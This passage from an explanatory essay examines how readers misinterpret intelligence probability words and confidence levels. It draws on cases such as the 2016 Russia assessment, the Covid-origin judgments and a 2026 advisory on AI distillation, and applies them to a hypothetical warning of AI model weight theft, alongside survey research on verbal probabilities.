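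- **Replace** confidence levels with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

They did not choose one, and instead invited readers to vote in a survey. As in 2019, ICD 203 does not define the three confidence levels.

The first option would probably help an AI company most in the short run, because every sender would then mean the same thing by "moderate". But better definitions would not be enough if readers never see them. Three public cases show how readers have treated the labels.

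### Russian interference in the 2016 election

In January 2017 the US government published a declassified assessment by the CIA, the FBI and the NSA of Russia's efforts to influence the 2016 presidential election. An introduction, ODNI's *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017), explained that intelligence judgments often include both a likelihood and a confidence level. The most disputed judgment, that Vladimir Putin and the Russian government had "aspired to help President-elect Trump's election chances when possible", was stated with a confidence level but no likelihood. All three agencies agreed with it, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

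That passage doesn't give a probability. A reader who takes "moderate" to mean about 50 or 60% will conclude that the NSA thought it little more likely than not that Putin wanted to help Trump. The NSA had said only that it agreed with the judgment but considered the evidence weaker than its partners did.

The NSA's reasons became public eight years later, in the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). The first draft had put three Russian aims into one finding: to undermine faith in American democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton and to help Trump. Everyone at the drafting meeting accepted high confidence for the first two, which had several good sources. The NSA and a few other participants objected to high confidence for the third, citing the limited sources, the lack of corroboration and the possibility of a different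 judgment. The drafters then separated the third aim so that it could have its own confidence levels.

The CIA's reviewers thought the NSA's level fitted the standards better because the judgment relied on one highly classified CIA report, while the definition of high confidence called for multiple sources. A senior CIA officer said of a key clause in that report that "five people read it five ways", although the reviewers found the drafters' reading the most consistent with the raw intelligence. The reviewers did not dispute the report's quality, but they found that the drafters had left out other credible reporting suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

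The review is limited as evidence because it gives only the CIA's view, and John Ratcliffe, the director who ordered it, was Trump's appointee. A bipartisan Senate committee had examined the same disagreement in 2020 and found it reasonable and openly debated. But the review is useful for showing how the two levels differ in practice, since a judgment based on a single source, even a credible one, should get less than high confidence.

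Press accounts of the review differed in emphasis. Reuters' *CIA review finds flaws but does not dispute finding Putin sought to* (2025) put both the flaws and the undisputed finding in its headline. NDTV's *Donald Trump's CIA Backs 2016 Assessment That Vladimir Putin Wanted Him To* led with the endorsement. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused the CIA's director of encouraging a rewriting of history. The reviewers themselves considered the assessment defensible as a whole but thought one confidence level was too high. It would be a mistake to treat the lower level as a retraction, because the NSA had agreed with the judgment while holding "moderate" confidence in it all along.

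A later ODNI release objected that the assessment cited no report in which Putin directly said the aim was to help Trump. If that is true, it is a good argument for lower confidence, but it does not show that the judgment was false, since people often infer an aim correctly from indirect evidence.

Readers also miscounted the agencies that endorsed the findings. There were four, including ODNI, but politicians and journalists repeatedly said that all 17 US intelligence agencies had endorsed them, until The New York Times and others published corrections in June 2017. The other 13 did not dissent. The CIA's review notes that the agency heads had excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau from the work, so the number of agencies behind the assessment mainly reflects who took part. Those that did relied on the same CIA report for the disputed judgment,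 so their agreement did not add independent evidence for it.

### The reported bounties in Afghanistan

In June 2020 The New York Times reported that US intelligence had concluded that a Russian military intelligence unit had offered Taliban-linked militants bounties for killing American and allied troops. According to further reporting, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had moderate confidence in that conclusion, and the NSA had less.

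Many of Trump's critics spoke of the bounties as an established fact, which moderate confidence did not justify. Trump wrote that intelligence officials had told him they "did not find this info credible". However, the National Intelligence Council defines moderate confidence as meaning that the information is credibly sourced and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for higher confidence.

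The matter came up again in April 2021, when the Biden administration announced sanctions on Russia for other reasons. A senior official told reporters that the intelligence agencies had "low to moderate confidence" that Russian intelligence officers had tried to encourage Taliban attacks, including with money. The official attributed the confidence level partly to the agencies' reliance on detainees' statements and partly to the difficulty of working in Afghanistan. The Daily Beast reported in its headline that US intelligence had walked back its claim.

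Yet the confidence level had hardly changed. "Low to moderate" also fairly describes the range in 2020, when the CIA had "moderate" confidence and the NSA had less. The difference was that an official now stated the level openly, to readers who had heard the original claim without it. They took "low to moderate confidence" to mean "probably not", but an agency that thinks something is improbable can call it "improbable".

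A low confidence level gives a reader good reason to expect the judgment to change. A judgment that depends on detainees could well prove wrong, because they may say what they think their captors want to hear, but the low confidence label does not mean that it already has.

An AI company could make the same error with a warning of weight theft. If its board was told "the government says our weights were stolen" and later heard that confidence was only moderate, directors might think the government had backed down. This is an inference from how journalists and politicians behaved, but it assumes only that directors would read "moderate" in its everyday sense.

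### The origin of Covid-19

The agencies' views on the origin of Covid-19 show why agencies should not be counted as votes. In August 2021 ODNI published a summary of an inquiry that President Biden had ordered. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency, the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory-associated incident was most likely. Three others could not settle on either explanation.

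Two agencies that had been undecided later took a position. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2023 that the Energy Department now favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA judged, also with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible.

| Date | Natural origin | Laboratory or research-related origin | Undecided |
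|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 5 (low confidence) | 1 (moderate) | 3 |
| After the Energy Department's change | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| After the CIA's change | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The last row assumes that no other agency had changed its view. If the agencies' views are counted as votes, natural origin wins in every row, but by a shrinking majority. Giving moderate confidence extra weight could make the result closer. Both methods treat the nine bodies as though each had investigated independently, but they largely shared the same intelligence and scientific papers, so agreement among them does not add evidence. ODNI's summary attributed their differences mainly to how they weighed that material and to gaps in it.

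When the CIA changed its position, the count changed even though the evidence was much the same. Officials told reporters that the new judgment came from a fresh look at existing information, not from new intelligence. A single new document, however, could change the judgments of all nine bodies at once.

News headlines tended to drop the confidence levels. "Most likely", in a headline about the Energy Department, suggests a fairly firm view, but the department had low confidence in it. Here, unlike in Afghanistan, readers saw the probability phrase first and paid less attention to the confidence level. "Most likely" may also have misled them because it can mean only that one explanation is more likely than each of the others. Some readers made the opposite mistake and dismissed the department's view because its confidence was low, without applying the same test to the four agencies and the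 council that disagreed, whose confidence was just as low.

A company might face a smaller version of this split if the FBI judged with moderate confidence that a state-backed actor likely obtained its weights, the NSA judged the same with low confidence, and the CIA could not decide. The company should not count this as two votes to one, or conclude that the NSA half-disagrees with the FBI. It would learn more by asking whether the agencies had the same reports. If they did, they differ in how they weigh the evidence. If the FBI had seen something the others had not, its judgment may deserve more attention.

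### "Moderate confidence" in the example warning

By the National Intelligence Council's definition, the example warning rests on information that is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for high confidence. That information might come from a single well-placed source, as with the disputed judgment on Putin's aims, or from several sources of middling quality. The executive cannot tell which from the label, and if analysts do choose "moderate" by default, the label may reflect office habit as much as the evidence.

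Even a "because" clause vague enough to protect the source would help. "Because we have one report that we cannot confirm" and "because our sources disagree about which files the intruder took" would both fit moderate confidence, but the company would investigate them differently. In the first case, the company may already have the confirming evidence in a record of an unusual transfer that the agency has never seen. Finding such a record could raise both the probability and the confidence level, but the company would learn less from finding nothing, because weight theft is hard to detect.

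The executive should also watch which of the two measures changes in later messages. If the agency writes next month that theft is still "likely" but now states high confidence, its estimate of the chance remains between 55 and 80%, and the evidence behind it has improved. If it writes "very likely" and keeps moderate confidence, the estimate has risen to between 80 and 95%, but the evidence still doesn't meet the agency's standard for high confidence.

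## Which claim the word "likely" is attached to

The example warning uses "likely" once but makes several claims. For all of them to be true, someone must have entered the company's network, reached the servers that hold the weights and copied out a complete set. The intruder must also have been working for a state, the file must have belonged to the newest model, and all of this must have happened this autumn. The warning does not address whether the thief can run the model, which takes suitable hardware, software that matches the model's design and, if the company encrypted the file, the key.

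Analysts could be unsure of any one of these claims and sure of the ones before it:

| What the analysts doubt | How they might write it |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone got in | An intruder likely entered the company's network. |
| Whether the intruder reached the weights | An intruder entered the network and likely reached the weights. |
| Whether the copying succeeded | An intruder reached the weights and likely copied out a complete set. |
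| Whether the thief can use them | An intruder copied the weights and can likely run the model. |
| Who did it | An intruder, likely working for a state, copied the weights. |

The company may have lost nothing if the first sentence is all the analysts have, whereas analysts who write the last one regard the theft as a fact. Someone summarizing either sentence in a hurry might still tell the board that "a state has likely hacked us".

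The example warning has two possible readings. "Likely" stands directly before "obtained", so the analysts may already know that a state-backed intruder is in the network and doubt only whether it got the file. In that case, the company should start looking for the intruder. Or "likely" may apply to the whole sentence, meaning there is a 55 to 80% chance that all of it is true. There may then never have been an intruder.

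The second reading also allows for thefts that the sentence does not describe. Suppose the analysts see a 60% chance that a state-backed group took the weights and a 15% chance that criminals or a lone employee did instead. "A state-backed actor likely obtained a copy" is then correct at 60%, but the chance that somebody has the weights is 75%. Adding detail to a claim never raises its probability, so a very specific warning may understate the danger that matters most to the company.

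### Multiplying the steps

Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that an intruder entered the network, a 65% chance that an intruder who got in reached the weights, and a 60% chance that one who reached the weights copied them out. The chance that all three happened is 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.60, or about 35%. On the ICD 203 scale, the first step is "very likely" and the other two are "likely", but the theft is "unlikely".

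If a theft requires three steps that are each "likely", its probability is between 17% (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), which is "very unlikely", and 51% (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80), which is a "roughly even chance". For the whole chain to reach 55%, three equally probable steps would each need a probability of about 82%, and five would each need about 89%. Adding a claim about the culprit lowers the probability further. If there is an 80% chance that a successful thief was working for a state, the 35% chance of theft becomes a 28% chance of state-backed theft.

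This calculation works only if each probability assumes that the previous step happened. An analyst could instead give the overall chance of each step, which already allows for the possibility that nobody got in. In the first example, the overall chances are 90% for entry, about 59% for reaching the weights and 35% for copying them. An analyst who gives overall chances would therefore call the copying "unlikely", while a colleague with the same beliefs who gives the chance of each step assuming the previous one happened would call it "likely". A reader can tell which kind of chance is meant only if the sentence includes a condition, such as "if the intruder reached the weights, it likely copied them". Without one, a reader who multiplies the probabilities may count the doubt about earlier steps twice.

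Analysts should not multiply the probabilities of the steps in a theft when they have evidence of the last step. If an agency finds the file on a foreign server, somebody must have copied it, whatever the company believes about its defences. Multiplying matters most when the agency has evidence of the entry, such as an intruder's tools on a company machine, and infers the later steps.

There may also be more than one route to the weights, since an employee with legitimate access does not need to break in. If there is a separate 10% chance that an employee copied the file, the total chance of theft rises from about 35% to about 42%. A company that works through only the most obvious chain may therefore underestimate that chance.

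### The September 2026 advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), released by NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, is the clearest public example of where US agencies place "likely" in a warning to AI companies. It concerns distillation, not weight theft. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distilling US models through millions of requests. Stealing weights would be unnecessary for one of the listed models, GPT-oss-20b, because OpenAI published them for anyone to download.

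The executive summary begins by stating as fact that China-based companies "are conducting systematic extraction of proprietary functionalities and capabilities" from US models. The first "likely" comes a few sentences later, where the agencies begin a sentence with "Likely with Chinese government awareness" and go on to state that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024. That "likely" applies only to the government's awareness, and the agencies accuse the companies of extraction without expressing any doubt.

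The attribution section begins the same way. It names the six companies and their campaigns as fact, then adds that China's AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The two phrases differ slightly, because a government could know that its AI industry relies on distillation without knowing what a particular company was doing. Neither phrase means that the government ordered, paid for or approved of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the government's awareness as an inference rather than a documented finding, and distinguishes it from state sponsorship.

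Some sentences without "likely" are judgments too. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also state the companies' motives, such as catching up with US models and avoiding detection, without a probability word. These judgments may well be right.

A statement is not certain just because it has no hedge. The agencies state without qualification that DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. This may be only a drafting error.

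In the advisory, the agencies are sure of what the companies did but unsure what the Chinese government knew. In the example warning, the analysts are unsure whether the theft happened, and they mention state backing only as part of their description of the actor. An executive who read the advisory before receiving the warning might assume that "likely" again referred to the state's role, and take the theft as established.

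### How news reports carried the word

Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) and AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) both quoted "likely with Chinese government awareness" in full and named the firms, not China, in their headlines. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) also kept the phrase, but at the end of a sentence of nearly 60 words. Anyone who read only that headline would have taken China to be the culprit. The headline of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, also names China, while the summary refers to "China-based AI companies". "China" can mean the place and not the government, but readers can't tell which from a headline.

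CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* changed the claim in its body text, which describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, and the sentence has no "likely". The article also treats distillation as a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", whereas the agencies had called it the core of the companies' own development work.

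Other reporters added doubt that the agencies had not expressed. AFP wrote that the six companies "allegedly" used millions of exchanges to steal capabilities. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, wrote that Moonshot AI "is said to have" pulled exchanges from US models and that Alibaba "is accused of" distilling them. Journalists normally write this way when they cannot check an accusation against a named company. But a reader who sees only the article may mistake the reporter's caution for the agencies' uncertainty and conclude that the agencies thought the distillation itself was only likely.

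Some reports also changed the description of what the companies had taken. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the copying of abilities as the theft of models. The Washington Examiner had made a similar change in April, although the White House memorandum, as Lawfare quotes it, described only "campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". An AI company's director who saw only such a report could reasonably think that the weights had been stolen.

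In most of these reports, the qualification appeared in the text but not in the headline. A warning may change in similar ways as it passes through a company, where somebody short of time also has to fit a qualified claim into a small space, such as a subject line or the first sentence of a briefing. This is an inference from only a few reports, all written by journalists rather than executives.

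### Phrases that sound like findings

"There is no evidence that anyone took the weights" describes the result of a search. It is true whether investigators have looked everywhere or barely started. Readers often take it to mean that nobody took the weights.

In April 2026, a company's statement about the evidence it had found was repeated as a statement about what had happened. OpenAI wrote in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that it had "found no evidence" that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. Reuters' *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* repeated this accurately in the text, but its headline read that OpenAI "says user data was not accessed". A summary on the Dunya News copy of the story went further, stating that "No data breach occurred." OpenAI had not said so, although it may well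 have been true.

The scope of the phrase can also change. A month later, in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI again said it had found no evidence of harm, but referred to "our production systems" instead of "our systems". The narrower wording, which covers only the systems that serve customers, may mean that something happened on other machines, or only that a different person wrote the statement. Both statements separately mentioned the company's intellectual property, which presumably includes its weights.

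Reports about Anthropic that April contain several of these phrases. After Bloomberg reported that a private online group was using the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access", according to Fortune (2026). That statement confirms only that a report exists and that Anthropic is investigating it. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* then reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of activity beyond a contractor's systems. In SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, this became "No Anthropic systems were affected", with the breach "contained" in the contractor's environment. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access, although "contained" suggests that the breach was over. The group was using the model,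 which does not require a copy of its weights.

Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets, had an intrusion in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) carefully distinguishes three states of knowledge. The company had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. Its published software "was verified clean", which means that someone had checked it and it had passed. The company was "still completing" its assessment of whether the intruder had affected customer data. A company responding to a warning of weight theft could use the same three categories, and its board should ask which one applies to the weights.

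"Consistent with" is weaker than it sounds, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations at once. A large night-time transfer is consistent with theft, but also with a scheduled backup. If such transfers are just as common when there has been no theft, seeing one doesn't change the probability of theft. But if the company would see one in 80% of thefts and only 20% of the time otherwise, a 35% chance of theft would rise to about 68%, from "unlikely" to "likely". To judge the evidence, the company therefore needs to estimate how often it would see the same thing without a theft.

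"May have accessed" gives no probability, and "accessed" could mean that an intruder had permission to open the file, opened it, or copied all of it. Someone who stole an administrator's password "may have accessed" everything the administrator could open. A company told that an intruder may have accessed its weights should ask whether there is any record that the file was opened and, if so, how much data left its network.

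### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Whether an unsuccessful search is reassuring depends on the probability that a real theft would have left traces the search could find. Suppose the chance of theft is two in three, about the middle of the "likely" band, and the company then searches its logs and finds nothing suspicious. For simplicity, assume the search would find nothing if there had been no theft.

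| Chance that the search would have found a real theft | Chance of theft after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 2% |

The third row can be derived from a hypothetical 300 companies in this position, 200 of which have had their weights stolen. The search finds 180 of those thefts and misses 20. It also finds nothing at the 100 companies that had no theft, so 120 companies have clean results, and 20 of them (17%) have lost their weights. If the search found only 10% of thefts, 280 companies would have clean results, and 180 of them (64%) would have lost their weights.

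To find traces of a theft, the company must have recorded activity on the right servers, kept the records since the autumn, and protected them from tampering, and its staff must recognise what they see. If the chances of these four are 90%, 90%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it, they multiply to only about a 52% chance of detecting a theft. A clean result would still leave about an even chance that the weights had been stolen.

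Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from its intruder and used AI models to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. Finding no tampering in a log like that is much stronger evidence that none occurred than finding none in a log that covers half the servers. But the decoys show that an intruder may try to mislead whoever reads the records.

A state-backed thief is probably harder to detect than an ordinary one. Suppose a company thinks three explanations are equally probable: a careless thief, a skilled thief and no theft. Its search would expose 90% of careless thieves but only 20% of skilled ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of a careless thief falls from 33% to 5%, while the chance of a skilled one rises from 33% to 42%. Theft is then less probable overall, but theft by a skilled thief, the kind the warning describes, is more probable.

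The company should therefore tell the agency what it searched as well as what it found. For example, if its logs for those servers go back only three weeks, the search could not have detected a theft in early autumn. An agency told only "We found nothing" could then lower its estimate too far.

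## What numbers readers hear in probability words

ODNI defines "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance, but the example warning doesn't include ODNI's table. An executive who has never seen the table has to guess a number from the word's everyday meaning. Psychologists have tested what numbers people choose, usually by showing them a sentence that contains a probability word and asking what chance the writer had in mind.

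### The US table in four formats

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 table on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two of the sentences. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant.

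The researchers randomly assigned the participants to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to open the full table, a third could hover over a term to see its range in a pop-up, and the last saw the range in brackets next to the term, as in "likely (55–80%)".

The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets. The link and the pop-up helped only a little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them used them. In the link group, 47% opened the table at least once, on average for only two of the eight sentences. The overlap was only 44% even among these people, and 49% among those who used the pop-up.

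The average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, which is inside the official range and a little above its midpoint of 67.5%. In a follow-up without any sentences, 809 people from the same pool gave an average of 75%. Individual estimates for "likely" varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in the main experiment, so one director could easily take the word in the example warning to mean 60% and another 86%.

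### How to score agreement

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the original scoring was too harsh. Wintle and colleagues had divided the overlap between the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75% therefore scored only 60%, even though that range lies entirely within the official one. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the same data using the share of the participant's range that fell inside the official range, which gives the same person 100%. Someone who answered 65 to 95% would score 38% on the old measure and 50% on the new one.

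When a participant's three figures were out of order, Wintle and colleagues had rearranged them. Mandel and Irwin instead dropped the 190 cases in which the lowest figure was above the highest.

| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimates inside the official range, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
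| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The re-analysis raised every score, but brackets still did far better than the other formats. The new measure seems fairer, because an analyst who writes "likely" means only that the chance lies somewhere in the band. However, it gives full marks to readers who are too precise, such as someone who thinks "likely" means 56 to 57%. Readers' best estimates avoid this problem, and brackets did much better on those too. With words alone, about four in ten best estimates fell outside the official range.

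The executive in the example, like one group of participants, saw only words. Even a link to ODNI's table would probably not help much if executives behave like these participants. Numeric ranges in brackets would help more, but Mandel and Irwin were cautious about recommending them because readers may mistake "55–80%", which only defines the word, for the analysts' margin of error for this particular theft.

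### The NATO scale

Mandel and Irwin also ran an experiment on the NATO scale, where "likely" means 60 to 90% and "unlikely" means 10 to 40%. The 1,202 participants were native English speakers from an online panel in Canada and the United States. They first saw NATO's list of terms, in most cases with the numbers, and then read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the version, it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. One group saw only the word, another saw the word with its range, and a third saw only the range.

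Among people who had seen the full table, average overlap with NATO's range was 40% for the word alone, 72% for the word with its range and 75% for the range alone. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant, so adding the word to the range had no detectable effect on agreement.

In the group that saw only words, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though these readers had seen the official terms moments earlier.

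Many of them may have meant that they did not know, since 23% of this group answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw the word and range and 3% of those who saw only the range. About 11% put their lowest, best and highest estimates all at roughly 50%, which suggests that they did not connect the word with a number. They were no less numerate than the others. When the researchers removed everyone who answered about 50%, the medians for both words moved into NATO's ranges.

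The forecast's wording, "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive," may have contributed to the problem, because readers saw the word "half" just before choosing a percentage. The example warning has no such cue, so the result probably exaggerates how many executives would read it as "fifty-fifty." Some still might, and they would then mistake a judgment that theft is more probable than not for no judgment either way.

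### Professionals and lay readers

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied how intelligence analysts interpret eight probability phrases in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked 34 Canadian analysts on a training course to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, could stand in for each phrase. The researchers used the ratings to draw new boundaries between the phrases. These boundaries fit the answers of 27 British analysts better than the official American and British scales did.

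In a study of climate reports, researchers set ranges for probability words using American readers' answers. Those ranges contained 41 to 50% of British and Australian readers' best estimates, while the climate panel's official ranges contained only 25 to 27%. The scale based on ordinary usage did better than the panel's, but it still missed at least half of the estimates because readers disagree too much for any single scale to suit them all.

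In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) showed 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that used probability words to link 12 people to an insurgent group. The participants estimated the chance that each person was a member. Their median for "likely" was 70%, close to the middle of the ICD 203 band. Their median for "remote chance" was 30%, with answers from 5% to 65%, although the British scale puts that term at 5% or less. Their median for "highly unlikely" was only 10%, which reverses the official order of the two terms.

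The Dutch participants were not native English speakers, which may explain some of this. Many people at AI companies are not native speakers either. If an agency told one of these companies that there was only "a remote chance" of theft, some of its staff might take that to mean a chance close to one in three.

People are more consistent with themselves than with each other. When some terms were repeated, the Dutch participants gave the same number as before 84% of the time. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that several earlier reviews found the same pattern, though other studies dispute how consistent individuals are.

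Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. They asked for participants' best estimates separately from their lowest and highest estimates, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay participants gave inconsistent figures for "likely" and "unlikely". Expertise seems to reduce the inconsistency, but it does not eliminate it.

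Studies differ on whether lay readers attach higher or lower numbers to probability words than professionals do. Dhami and colleagues cite an early study in which people who used intelligence assessments gave the terms lower numbers than the analysts who wrote the assessments did. *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks* (Harris, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite in medicine, where lay people gave higher numbers than ear, nose and throat surgeons for ten common expressions of risk.

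Both results would make sense if lay readers pull probability words towards the middle of the scale. This would raise their estimates of surgical risks, which are mostly small, and lower their estimates for words such as "likely". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes this pull in studies of the climate panel's terms, where readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, also found that lay people put the European Commission's terms for drug side effects far above their official values, most of which are very small. In the 33 health studies they reviewed, estimates for "rare" averaged about 10%, while the Commission reserves the term for risks of 0.1% or less.

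But readers do not shift every term toward 50%. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, they overestimated "very unlikely" and underestimated "very likely", as expected, yet their average for "likely" was above the middle of the official band. The event being described also seems to matter. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". The average answer was 48, and 10 of the 19 said 50 or fewer. A group of 112 hikers, climbers and skiers who use the forecasts averaged 50.

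| Readers | Subject | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, mainly Australian | US intelligence reports | 73% (mean) |
| Dutch analysts and cadets | Membership of an insurgent group | 70% (median) |
| Members of the public | Climate reports | 54% (mean) |
| North American online panel, words only | Survival of displaced civilians | About 50% (median) |
| Scottish avalanche forecasters | Avalanches | 48% (mean) |

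The table shows that no single figure captures how people interpret the word. The studies asked different people different questions, so the table cannot show how much of the variation comes from the subject matter alone. The two studies closest to the example warning asked about intelligence judgments on security threats. They gave the two highest figures, both inside ODNI's band.

### "Moderate confidence" heard as a number

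The warning's confidence level can also change the probability a reader infers. It should affect only the width of the reader's range, since it describes how good the evidence is. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, however, confidence terms shifted people's estimates up or down more than they changed the width of the range. Both analysts and lay participants confused confidence with probability in this way.

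Suppose an executive takes "likely" to mean 70%. After reading "We have moderate confidence in this judgment", the executive should keep 70% as the best guess but consider a wider range around it, perhaps 50 to 90%. An executive who made the participants' mistake might lower the best guess to 60% instead. Journalists and politicians seem to have made a similar mistake over the Afghan bounties, but they may have had political reasons to play the claim up or down. The experiments suggest that people confuse confidence with probability even without such reasons.

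### From survey participants to executives

None of these participants is known to have run an AI company. The researchers recruited most of them online, and the participants had no personal stake in their answers. Applying the results to an executive whose newest model may have been stolen is therefore an inference.

An executive should do better in some ways. With so much at stake, they would probably read the warning several times, and they could ask the sender what "likely" means. Executives may also be more numerate than the general public. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, more numerate participants agreed better with the official ranges, but the correlation was only 0.25, which means many numerate people still missed those ranges.

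In other ways an executive might do worse. Survey participants have no reason to want a particular answer about Afghanistan, but an executive has strong reasons to hope that the weights are safe. The executive may also already have views about the company's defences, how officials talk and what the sender wants the company to do. That hope and each of these views can change what a probability word seems to mean.

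### The reader's prior belief

People tend to interpret a probability word according to what they already think about the event. Wintle and colleagues summarise surveys on climate reports in which the numbers people gave for the same phrases correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The researchers who ran the surveys suggested motivated reasoning as one cause, but they only measured these beliefs, so something else about the participants could explain the correlation. Wintle and colleagues looked for a similar effect with intelligence reports and found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates. But they asked only whether people were liberal or conservative, not what they thought about Afghanistan or the Islamic State.

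Beliefs about how common an event is can have a similar effect. Serious complications after surgery are fairly rare, and in one study that Harris and colleagues describe, the middle half of surgeons and anaesthetists put a "high" risk of complications between 10 and 40%. They seem to have meant "high for surgery". The avalanche forecasters may have done the same. Ebert and colleagues note that "triggering is likely" belongs to the second-highest danger level. By one estimate, the true chance of setting off an avalanche on a given slope at that level is at most 10%. Forecasters who know such estimates have good reason to give "likely" a lower number than it would usually get.

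In the example, this would probably lower the number an executive hears. No such warning is publicly known, so an executive could easily regard weight thefts as very rare and take "likely" to mean "likely, for something that hardly ever happens". An executive who believed the company's security was excellent would also tend to hear a lower number. A security chief who had warned for years that the servers were exposed might instead hear "very likely".

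Executives can reasonably weigh a warning against what they already know, but if they also let that knowledge change how they read the probability word, they count it twice. Suppose an executive put the chance of theft at 10% before the warning, and settles on a figure halfway between that and the agency's. If the executive reads "likely" as 67%, the result is about 39%. If the same scepticism has already lowered the executive's reading of "likely" to 50%, the result is 30%. The analysts may also have allowed for the rarity of such thefts before they chose the word, in which case the executive is correcting for something the estimate already includes.

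### The severity of the outcome

The seriousness of an outcome can also change how people understand a probability word. Harris and colleagues cite five studies as evidence, and Andreadis and colleagues thought the effect likely enough to pool results for mild and severe outcomes separately. But seriousness could plausibly work in two ways, which would shift a reader's interpretation in opposite directions.

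Politeness is one reason a reader may hear a higher number than the writer meant. Speakers often soften bad news, as Teigen explains. A doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may tell the patient that it is "possibly" malignant. Patients often recognise the understatement and assume the chance is higher than the word suggests. An executive who thought an official was breaking the news gently might likewise hear 85 or 90% in "likely". An analyst who follows ICD 203 is not supposed to soften anything, but the executive may not know that.

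The other is caution about disasters. Ebert and colleagues suggest that some avalanche forecasters regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high, since the result could be fatal. Such a forecaster would feel it was irresponsible to say "unlikely" and might use "likely" for chances well below half. An executive who assumed that intelligence agencies talk this way about grave threats would take the example warning to mean a chance of less than 55%.

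The avalanche study is weak evidence for this second effect. It did not compare severe avalanches with harmless ones, and avalanches on a given slope are rare as well as dangerous, so rarity alone could explain the low numbers. End users asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche also gave lower figures for "likely" than those asked for a percentage chance. End users averaged 59% across all question formats and 50% on the slopes question, which was the only one the forecasters answered.

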